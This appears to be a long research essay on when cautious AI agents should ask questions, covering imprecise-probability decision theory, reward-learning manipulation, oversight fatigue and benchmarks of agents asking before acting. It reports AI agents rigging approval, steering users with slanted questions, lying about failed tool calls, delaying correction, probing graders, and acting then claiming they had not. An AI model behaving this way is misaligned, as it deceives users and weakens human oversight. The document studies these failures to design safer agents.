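The pessimist is much more cautious than an ordinary agent about deleting the folder, but under the first measure it is still curious enough to ask.

The last column shows a stricter pessimist, which judges each possible state separately and ignores how likely it is. If the folder holds needed records, asking about it wastes the person's time and saves nothing, so asking is worth −1, silence is worth 0, and this agent never asks. Making the question easier to answer doesn't help, because asking is still worse than silence in that state if it takes any of the person's time.

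The difference depends on how low *p* might be. Asking has a positive worst-case value only if the lowest plausible *p* is above 0.1. An assistant that knows nothing about the folder has the most to learn, but under this form of pessimism it has no reason to ask.

Minimax regret is a different kind of pessimism that avoids this result because it counts a missed opportunity as a loss, which the stricter pessimist did not. It compares each choice with the best choice in the same state and picks the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Leaving the folder alone falls short by 10 if the folder is junk, and deleting it falls short by 100 if it isn't. Asking falls short by 1 in both states, so the agent asks even if *p* could be anything.

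### When free evidence hurts

Free evidence can also make a pessimist worse off by its own standards. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and offers a bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The bet is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should accept it.

There is also a sealed envelope holding a red or a black card. The agent knows nothing about the probability *q* that the card is red, except that the coin doesn't affect it. Before deciding on the bet, the agent can find out for free whether the coin matches the card (heads with red or tails with black).

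The chance of a match is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½, whatever *q* is. So

P(heads | match) = ½*q* / ½ = *q*, and P(heads | no match) = 1 − *q*.

*q* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability of heads after either answer could be too. This spreading of a precise probability is called dilation. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) presents a case with the same structure, in which someone paints over the faces of a coin.

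After either answer, the bet's expected value could be as low as −1, so the pessimist refuses it and gets 0. If it can foresee this, it expects 0 from learning the answer and 0.5 from not learning it, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.5 to avoid hearing the answer.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains a similar example by treating the credal set as a committee. Here, one member is sure the card is red and another is sure it is black. Either would welcome the answer if they could decide alone, because they would bet only when they expected heads, which would raise their expected gain from 0.5 to 1. But the committee follows its most pessimistic member, so the second member vetoes the bet after a match and the first vetoes it after a mismatch. Since the bet would be vetoed either way, every member prefers not to learn the answer.

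### Committing to a plan

The problem disappears if the agent chooses a complete plan before it hears the answer and then follows it. There are four such plans.

| Plan | Expected value | Lowest value over all *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only after a match | (3*q* − 1)/2 | −0.5 |
| Bet only after a mismatch | (2 − 3*q*)/2 | −0.5 |

The pessimist picks the first plan and keeps its 0.5. The information is useless to it but does no harm. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information.

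Ye calls an agent that keeps to its plan "resolute" and proves more generally that more informative evidence can't hurt such an agent. Better evidence makes more plans available. For example, someone with a 90% reliable weather forecast can imitate someone with an 80% reliable one by occasionally acting against the forecast, but the reverse is impossible. The extra plans do no harm because a resolute agent is certain to follow the one it judged best at the start.

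*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proves that free information never has negative value for a pessimist that evaluates plans in advance, provided that the available plans include those that ignore the information. Without those plans, the information can have negative value. In one of Iskandar's examples, an agent has to choose a different act after each answer, and its guaranteed value falls from 0 to −0.5.

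The objection to resoluteness is that it can require an agent to do something it no longer thinks best. After a match, the agent believes the probability of heads might be 0, yet its plan requires it to bet. Many decision theorists therefore prefer "sophisticated" choice, in which the agent predicts what it will want later and plans accordingly. The coin example assumes sophisticated choice. Ye takes no side, and suggests that the dispute may depend on whether an agent is one continuing whole or a series of momentary selves.

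Designers can settle the matter for a software agent by computing its plan in advance and preventing it from reconsidering. This is easy when the problem involves only a coin and two possible answers. An assistant that runs for months will get answers that its plan doesn't cover, and will then have to make a new decision.

### A more permissive rule

Bradley and Steele keep sophisticated choice and change the decision rule. Their rule rejects an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

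After the agent learns about the match, the rule rejects neither betting nor refusing, so the agent can't predict which it will do. To the committee member who is sure the card is red, learning could therefore be worth 1, 0.5, 0 or −0.5, depending on what the agent then chooses. Paying 0.1 to stay ignorant is worth 0.4. Since that lies between the best and worst results of learning, the rule allows both learning and paying to stay ignorant.

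Bradley and Steele prove that their rule always allows an agent to accept free evidence. For each probability function in the agent's set, the rule permits the act with the highest expected utility, whatever the agent learns. By Good's theorem, learning could then turn out at least as well as not learning under that function, so none of the functions rules it out. They conclude that an agent may rationally avoid free evidence, as long as it isn't required to. They also argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities does better. Worst-case rules rank every option, but they violate the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third one shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Such reversals can require an agent to pay to avoid evidence.

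This is a reasonable account of what rationality permits, but it makes a poor safety rule. Suppose *p* for the folder could be as high as 0.995. At that value, deleting is worth 9.45 and asking only 8.95, so the rule permits deletion, even though the expected value of deleting could be as low as −45. Designers could add a tie-breaker that picks the permitted option with the best worst case. But the agent would then refuse the coin bet after hearing the answer, and so would give up some value to avoid hearing it.

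Other philosophers have tried to keep more of Good's theorem. Ye reports that Das proposes a specific decision rule for agents with imprecise probabilities and claims only that free evidence is valuable to agents that follow it. Molinari separates valuing evidence from choosing to collect it. An agent may value what its better-informed self knows in the sense that it trusts that self as an expert. Molinari proves that agents with imprecise probabilities do this under two weakened definitions of trust. They may still pay to avoid the evidence, so we can infer little from the result about whether such an agent will ask.

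### When a pessimist pays too much

Pessimism can also make an agent too eager to ask. Suppose an agent can choose between two acts and has no idea which of two states it is in. The first act yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the second act does the reverse.

Either act could yield 0, so the pessimist's guarantee is 0. If it knew the state, it could always get 1, so learning the state is worth 1 to it. An ordinary agent that gives the first state probability *x* can already expect the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. For that agent, learning the state is worth the smaller of the two, which is at most 0.5. The pessimist therefore values the information at least twice as much as any ordinary agent does.

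If asking the question reduces the payoff by 0.8, the pessimist asks, because asking guarantees it 0.2. But choosing an act by coin toss would give it an expected payoff of 0.5 in either state. If the agent can randomise, the expected payoff it can guarantee without the answer rises to 0.5, so the value of the answer falls to 0.5.

Iskandar proves that this can happen in general, using payoffs of +1 and −1, which double all the figures. It happens because a pessimist may use different probabilities to judge its position with and without the information. In the example, the first act is worst when the second state is certain, and the second act is worst when the first state is certain, but no single probability makes both acts worthless. Iskandar also proves that if randomising is allowed, the pessimist's value for perfect information never exceeds the highest value under a single probability.

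A designer who asks what a question is worth could therefore mean its value to an agent with a particular decision rule, or the range of values an ordinary agent would give it under the different plausible probabilities. For the folder, with *p* between 0.5 and 0.99, a free answer is worth 5 to the pessimist. To an ordinary agent, it is worth between 1, at *p* = 0.99, and about 9.1, the peak found earlier. Someone who checked only the two ends of the range would miss that peak. Iskandar shows that for perfect information the lowest value is always at an extreme point of the credal set, but the highest may be in the interior.

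The gap can be large in practice. Iskandar applies the method to a standard model of chemotherapy side effects, which compares ordinary care with a treatment meant to keep patients out of hospital. Twelve combinations of assumptions, plus mixtures of them, are consistent with the evidence. Perfect information is worth about £329 per patient under the reference assumptions, but between £84 and £514 across the whole set, and the pessimist's value is £189. Which treatment is better also depends on the assumptions. If the research needed to be worth £250 per patient, someone relying on the reference figure alone would wrongly conclude that the case for it was settled.

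### Conditions for a coherent split

An agent can coherently be pessimistic about acts and optimistic about information only if it doesn't have to apply both attitudes to the same thing. This is easiest when acting and learning use separate channels. Suppose the folder contains an unknown program. Running it would be informative but might lose 100, which is a reason to refuse. If the assistant adds a curiosity bonus to the worst-case value, the bonus has no effect on this choice below 100 and overrides its caution above 100. Asking the owner what the program does carries no such risk, so the assistant can be as curious as it likes without becoming less careful. When an agent can learn only by acting, caution has to come first, as in methods that explore optimistically inside a safe set.

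Queries also have to be harmless and use few resources. Suppose asking a question lowers the agent's payoff by at most *c*, whatever the answer. The agent could ask and then do what it would have done anyway, which would lower its guarantee by at most *c*. An agent that commits to the plan with the best worst case will do at least that well, so asking *n* questions lowers its guarantee by at most *nc*. For example, a designer could allow the assistant five questions that each lower its payoff by at most 1, and know that its guarantee will fall by at most 5.

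This lets even the strictest pessimist be curious. Asking still doesn't improve its worst case, but the designer has decided that a small, known loss is acceptable. The argument fails if a question can do serious harm, for example by revealing a secret, because *c* is then no longer small.

Within that budget, optimism can decide what to ask about. Suppose the assistant has one question left and two folders. Deleting the first would be worth 10 if it is junk, which has a probability between 0.5 and 0.995. Deleting the second would be worth 30, with a probability between 0.05 and 0.6. Compared with leaving both alone, and after the cost of 1, the questions have these values:

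| Folder | Lowest value of asking | Highest value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 8.95 |
| Second | 0.5 | 17 |

A pessimist would ask about the first folder and an optimist about the second. If the optimist is wrong, it has wasted one question, and both folders are still there. Choosing well among questions matters even when they yield the same amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024) proves in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that for an ordinary agent with finitely many acts, a small amount of the most useful information always has some value, while a small amount of the least useful kind almost never does.

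The agent must not treat the optimistic figure as a belief to act on. An assistant that took 0.995 as the probability that the first folder is junk would delete it without asking, since deleting would then be worth 9.45. The figure is a reason to look into the folder, but it isn't evidence about what the folder contains. Similarly, a random draw can make Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent defer to its mentor, but the agent doesn't use that draw to judge its own plans.

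The agent's optimism about information must also account for how cautiously it will use the answer. Suppose the person approves every deletion of junk and mistakenly approves at most 5% of deletions of needed records. A "yes" then raises the lowest plausible probability that the first folder is junk from 0.5 to about 0.95. Deleting it is now worth at least 4.8, so the assistant goes ahead.

If the error rate could be 20%, a "yes" raises the lowest probability only to 0.83, and deleting could be worth −8.3. An assistant that optimistically assumed a reliable answer would ask, hear "yes" and still leave the folder alone. It could repeat this with every folder on the disk, using up the person's time without deleting anything. The assistant should therefore use optimism to choose only among questions with at least one possible answer that would change its cautious choice of action. Here, it might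 ask whether another copy of the records exists, and could then check the answer.

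## When does seeking information become dangerous?

The question budget in the previous section works only if a question can do little harm. Asking a folder's owner whether the folder is junk is that kind of question. But an agent also chooses whom to ask, how to word the question, what the person sees before answering and whether to wait for the answer. Any of these choices can do damage, even if the agent never runs a risky experiment like those that doomed Cohen and colleagues' curious agent.

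### Picking the manager who says yes

Suppose the assistant needs approval from either of two managers to delete the folder. Neither knows what the folder contains. One approves nine requests in ten and the other approves half. If the assistant earns 10 for an approved deletion and 0 after a refusal, it expects 9 from the first manager and 5 from the second, so it asks the first.

Neither manager's answer is evidence about the folder, so the probability that it is junk stays at 0.8, and deleting it is still worth −12 on average to the owner. Asking the first manager therefore leads to an expected loss of 10.8 for the owner, and asking the second leads to an expected loss of 6. The assistant prefers to ask the first manager, even though this is worse for the owner, because its reward depends on the answer and not on whether the folder is junk.

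Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximise it. They call a learning process riggable if the agent can push it towards a reward that is easier to earn. In an unriggable process, the agent's behaviour makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to learn:

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h* | π) · *e*(*h*) is the same for every policy π.

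Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations, and *e*(*h*) is the average of the reward functions the agent might hold after that history, weighted by their probabilities. In the managers example, the sum is 0.9*R*<sub>yes</sub> + 0.1*R*<sub>no</sub> if the agent asks the first manager and 0.5*R*<sub>yes</sub> + 0.5*R*<sub>no</sub> if it asks the second. The process is riggable because these sums differ.

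An agent can still manipulate a process that passes this test. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour still has an even chance of being the rewarded one, so the expected reward function is unchanged. But the program makes the swap because losing is much easier than winning.

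A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent's history only gives evidence of those facts:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*),

where μ ranges over the possible environments. Assistance games meet this condition by design, because the person's objective is fixed before the agent does anything. An agent in such a game would gain nothing from the generous manager, provided it knew how the managers decide.

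Armstrong and colleagues also simulated a child who learns from a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. Each step the child takes reduces the reward by 0.1. In one version, the child knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it never asked. Without an answer on record, it could keep treating the two careers as equally likely to be right, and it became a banker for a nominal score of 4.9. Its score was −0.1 under the reward function it had avoided learning. In another version, the child knew that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It still went to ask its mother, which wasted 0.4 under either reward function. The same flaw made the agent ask too little in the first version and too much in the second.

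Their remedy ties the reward to an answer that the agent cannot affect. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write in the envelope itself. If they instead specify what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. In the child example, the rule was to follow whatever the mother would say if asked, and the agent went straight to the right career whenever it already knew her answer.

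The remedy requires designers to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process which people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. This complicates corrigibility, because people may need to repair the learning process itself, as Carey's example of an agent with a sign error showed, and an agent that could benefit from a repair has a reason to influence it.

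### Steering people with honest questions

An agent can also influence an answer through its choice of question. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A language model asked a shopper to compare two features, the shopper answered truthfully, and a separate program recommended one of two products. That program had no information about which product had a sponsor.

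In one case, headphones A scored 9 out of 10 on one feature, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life, while the sponsored headphones B scored 4, 10 and 6. The assistant asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more. A shopper who cared mainly about comfort said "comfort", but so did one who cared mainly about the first feature, since neither cared much about battery life. The recommender chose B for both, although A was worth 0.76 to the second shopper and B only 0.53.

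Over 40 cases, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% after slanted ones. The slanted questions harmed the shopper in 12 cases and helped in none. But Li had explicitly told the model to leave out the rival's strength. When the instructions only mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product, the choices did not change. The experiment shows that slanted questions can work, but its products and shoppers were artificial, so it does not show that shopping assistants ask such questions.

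Checking the final recommendation did not expose the problem. A language model judged 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. The same model flagged all 20 slanted questions when it checked whether they covered the trade-off between the products. Auditors should therefore check which questions an agent asks as well as how it uses the answers.

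An agent can learn to steer people without being instructed to if its training rewards the result. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while behaving normally with everyone else.

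Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### Hiding things from the person

An agent can affect a person's answer by changing what the person sees before answering. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither player sees everything. In its definition, an action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information.

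Even an assistant that fully shares the person's goals may have reason to interfere. Suppose someone wants to install software and sees three versions. Only one is compatible with their other programs, and only the assistant knows which. A person who picks at random succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant hides the two incompatible versions, the person always succeeds.

The assistant's policy as a whole supplies information even though it hides some versions. A person who knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions can learn from the shortened list which one will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies never interferes when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy. They also prove that the assistant does not need to hide anything if it can explain what it knows without limit or effort. Real explanations take time and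 people may misunderstand them, so some filtering will remain useful.

The more worrying case is a disguised query. Suppose a person is choosing between two ordinary computers on a shared cluster. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics, and it doesn't know which the person prefers. It can make one of the two ordinary computers look like a graphics machine and watch which one the person picks. The person loses little, since the two computers are almost equally good, and the assistant learns about their preference. Within the model, this can be the best policy. But the person chose based on a false description, and the model leaves out what happens if they discover this and stop trusting the display.

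The remedy is to let people state their preferences directly. Emmons and colleagues show that giving only the assistant a way to send messages doesn't remove the incentive, because the person has the information the assistant lacks. An assistant that can ask has little reason to disguise its questions, unless it has so many decisions to make that asking each time would be a burden.

Human error can give an assistant another reason to withhold information. In one example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The assistant can show a full manual that gives the exact values or a summary that says only which setting is better. In the paper's model, people make fewer mistakes when more seems to be at stake. With the summary, the better setting always appears to be worth 4, and the person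 gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, they get 3.86 on average, because they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1. This advantage is tiny and depends entirely on the model of error, so it's a weak reason to withhold the manual.

Sharing the person's goals can also make an assistant more open. In another example, an assistant installs software on a machine that doesn't record errors, and the installation fails half the time. Running an experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't, so a person who can't tell which happened should not run it. The best assistant turns error recording on. The person then runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and gets 0.5 on average instead of 0.

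### Learning first and accepting correction later

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an agent with other ways to learn may put off a person's correction until it has used them. In the earlier off-switch example, waiting for the person's decision was worth 5 and studying the plan first was worth 5.9. If the delay lowers the outcome by 0.5, studying first still appears to be worth 5.4, which is more than 5, so the agent puts off the correction.

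The postponed correction may never come, because of the problem of fully updated deference. The 5.9 also depends on the agent's own estimate that, after studying, it would judge the plan with a 1% error rate. If the real rate were 30%, the delay would be worth only 2.5.

| | Agent's study is 99% accurate | Agent's study is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the person's decision now | 5 | 5 |
| Delay, study, then decide alone | 5.4 | 2.5 |

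The agent gains 0.4 by delaying if its estimate is right and loses 2.5 if it isn't. On these figures, designers should forbid the delay unless they are at least 86% sure that the agent can judge its own accuracy.

Trying to remove the temptation by limiting what the agent can learn can backfire. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an assistant with less information defers less often. They also prove that an assistant can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows. It is therefore better to let the agent study and report its findings, as long as a pending order to stop takes priority over the study.

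### Learning how the grader works

An agent that works for a score can raise it by improving its work or by learning how the grader operates. If it can't do the task, it has only the second option, and the formula for the value of information assigns that knowledge an extremely high value. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents that attacked an outside company in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how a test scored their work.

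The formula counts information as valuable if it raises the score, whether the information is about the task or the grader. Designers therefore have to separately bar the agent from investigating the grader.

### What questions take from people

Information-seeking can also harm people who have nothing to do with the score. The first section treated reading a file as a nearly harmless probe because it changes nothing on the disk. But if the folder holds medical records, reading them invades someone's privacy, and quoting them in a question to a colleague exposes them to another person. The formula for the value of information leaves out this harm unless designers add a penalty for it. Anthropic has given the automatic check in its coding agent explicit rules about which information is sensitive and where it may go. In one internal case, the agent failed to upload a report to a company drive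 and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the check blocked it.

To measure how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of each tester's prompts with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. People may be more careful with their own files.

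Asking questions does not make an assistant safe if the person answering rarely catches harmful actions. In the folder example, asking was worth 7 − 20*r*, where *r* is the fraction of harmful deletions that the person wrongly approves. If the person catches 13.6% of them, asking is worth about −10.3. If they catch 5%, it is worth −12, the same as deleting the folder without asking.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests and then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The test set had 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to classify. With *C* = 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. The assumed decline in reliability guarantees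 this general pattern, so the simulation doesn't prove that real reviewers behave this way. Real reviewers are probably less reliable than the simulated one, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start.

Bad approvals also mislead an agent that learns from them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An agent that predicts future permissions from past ones could mistake approvals given out of fatigue for real preferences.

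Showing people fewer permission prompts helps only if they judge the remaining ones well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested letting people write their own rules for what an agent could do. They saw fewer prompts about actions that exceeded the task but approved more of them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

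The content of an approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A person who sees "delete 15,000 photographs, with no backup" is more likely to object than one who sees a line of code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval.

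### Holding questions to the same standard as actions

Applying the same caution to queries as to other actions seems to remedy many of these dangers. Suppose the assistant may ask a question only if the harm from asking could not exceed a fixed limit. The figures below are illustrative.

| Query | Worst harm from asking | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner if the folder is junk | 1 (an interruption) | Blocked | Allowed |
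| Ask a colleague, quoting medical records | 50 (a broken confidence) | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ask the generous manager | 1 (an interruption) | Blocked | Allowed |

With a limit of 1, the rule protects the records and allows the useful question. It would also stop an agent from breaking into a computer or delaying a shutdown to learn something. A limit of 0 blocks every question, because each one takes some of a person's time.

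The rule should count only the harm that asking itself could cause. If the assistant also counted what might follow from a mistaken "yes", the worst case of asking the owner would be a loss of 101, and no question about the folder could pass unless the limit were that high. This is too strict, because the assistant doesn't have to act on the answer. It can ask freely and apply its caution again when it decides whether to delete.

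But the rule then still lets the assistant ask the generous manager, since the question itself is harmless. It allows slanted questions for the same reason. The damage comes from rewarding the assistant for the approval, and only changing how it learns its reward can prevent that.

Li tried applying caution to the recommendation. The program considered every set of preferences consistent with the shopper's answer and accepted a product only if the shopper could lose at most 0.05 by taking it. After the slanted question about headphones, the possible loss was 0.53, so the program rejected both pairs. After a fair question, which compared the two features on which the headphones differed, the possible loss was 0.0225 or 0.0275, depending on the answer. Both losses are within the 0.05 limit but would exceed a limit of 0.02.

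Across the 40 cases, the program accepted a recommendation 34 times after a neutral question and 16 times after a slanted one. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 cases, but after a slanted question the program accepted it in only four of them. Asking a neutral question as a backup gave no better results than asking it first, so starting with a neutral question was more efficient than asking a slanted one and guarding against the answer.

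To limit demands on people's attention, a penalty for each question works better than a ban. In Turan's model, each question to a tired reviewer lowers the reliability of later answers by 2 percentage points. For a decision like the one about the folder, that reduces the value of asking by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. If ten such decisions are still to come, the penalty for a question now is 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5. An answer worth 8 still justifies asking, but one worth 3 no longer does. Designers have to penalise disguised queries too. Otherwise, a high penalty on overt questions would push the agent towards learning people's preferences covertly.

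No version of the rule can eliminate all influence. Even a plain question about the folder may remind its owner that the records exist and prompt a wish to keep them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI can change. It finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or make the AI too risk-averse to be practical. An assistant that must never affect what its user wants could not ask about the folder at all, so designers have to decide which kinds of influence to allow. They might let the assistant remind the owner about the records but not choose the wording most likely to get a "yes".

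## Do language-model agents ask before they act?

In their written guidelines, Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to ask when a request is unclear and to take care with actions that could do lasting harm. Usage data and several benchmarks from 2026 give some idea of how well models follow these guidelines.

### What developers tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask for clarification when there is "genuine ambiguity". They count asking more questions than necessary on simple tasks as a fault, along with needless refusals and warnings. They also don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked.

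Claude should generally hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones. In the folder example, the person asked for disk space, but the assistant chose this particular folder itself, so the stricter standard would presumably apply.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to accept correction and not undermine human oversight, even if it is confident in its reasoning. This addresses the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent stops deferring to humans once it has learned enough.

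The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has an example much like the folder one, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It says the model should avoid such mistakes by working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". The model should also control side effects, to limit the damage when it understands a task but carries it out badly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details itself while controlling side effects.

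Phrases like "genuine ambiguity" and "as appropriate" let the model decide how unsure it must be before it asks. That is reasonable, because the right threshold depends on what a mistake would destroy, but it makes the advice hard to check. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 80% confident and one that asks whenever it is less than 99% confident could both be following it.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

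Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions themselves, so a Claude model classified the tasks by complexity and grouped the reasons for stopping.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks got harder. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

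The most common reasons were as follows.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
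| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Of the stops, only the 11% made to get approval closely resemble the question about the folder. Nearly a third of the interruptions were made to supply context or corrections, and some of these may be cases where Claude should have asked.

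The data can't show whether Claude asked at the right times, because they don't distinguish needless questions from vital ones or include the questions Claude failed to ask. Complex tasks probably also give an agent more chances to ask, so one that asked at random moments might show the same pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the figures.

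Anthropic also looked at 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that could recognise irreversible actions could therefore ask before each one without asking very often. Anthropic did not report how often the agents asked before taking such actions.

### Acting when the agent should stop

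A benchmark can count how often an agent fails to ask a necessary question, because its designers know which cases call for one. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools for jobs such as managing files, sending email and booking travel. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

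An agent earns credit only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Liu and colleagues ran each of 17 models once on every task.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
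| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

A model that completed the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back correctly in the second. Newer models were not reliably better either. Later versions of GPT-5 became better at acting but worse at holding back, while Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at holding back.

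Models handled some problems much better than others. On average, they got 67% of pairs right when the problem was a missing tool, but only 28% when it was conflicting evidence. A missing tool may be easier to handle because it prevents the agent from finishing, whereas an agent can pick one of two conflicting records and carry on.

The stakes made almost no difference. About half of the tasks required the agent to change something, for example by deleting a file, and the rest required it only to provide information. When the models should have held back, they refused or asked in 63% of the tasks that required a change and 62% of the others. In the folder example, by contrast, the threshold for deleting depended heavily on how much the assistant could destroy.

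The benchmark measures caution better than curiosity because it gives a refusal the same credit as a question. An assistant that explained why it was leaving the folder alone would score as well as one that asked the owner about it, though only the second could then free the disk space.

### Seeing the problem and carrying on

An agent that acts wrongly may not have noticed any reason for doubt, or it may have noticed one and acted anyway. The first agent needs to look more carefully for such reasons, while the second needs to let its doubts guide its actions more reliably.

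Some problems in AgentAbstain appear only while the agent is working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had returned evidence of the problem before the agent went ahead. This doesn't prove that the agent noticed the evidence, because a model can fail to use information in its context.

Some agents' own words show that they had identified a reason to stop before they acted. GPT-5.4 repeated a label reading "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected material. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for checking a payment was missing, then transferred $500 without authorisation. A reminder to watch for problems would probably not have helped these models.

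Other agents checked for problems too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to send $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

What the agent tells the user matters too. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it had not. In another 17.8%, it did not take the harmful action but never refused or asked a question. The second outcome is safer, but the user may not learn that anything needs attention.

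### Asking when the answer would change nothing

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet, and found the opposite tendency. Their 4,320 puzzles involve assigning objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people to partners. Each puzzle leaves out a preference, leaves the group's objective open, or sets requirements that may be impossible to meet.

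Suppose a group hasn't decided whether low rent matters more than a short commute. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent should choose it without asking. In general, let Γ(*p*) be the set of acceptable choices if the group's full preferences were *p*. The agent should act whenever

⋂<sub>*p*</sub> Γ(*p*) ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one choice is acceptable under every possible *p*. If each possibility has an acceptable choice but they share none, the agent should ask. If no apartment meets the requirements, a question about preferences can't help, so the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

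Acting was correct in half of the puzzles, and a question or a change was correct in the other half.

| Model | Errors when it should have acted | Errors when it should have asked or proposed a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 303 of 2,160 (14%) | 18 of 2,160 (0.8%) |
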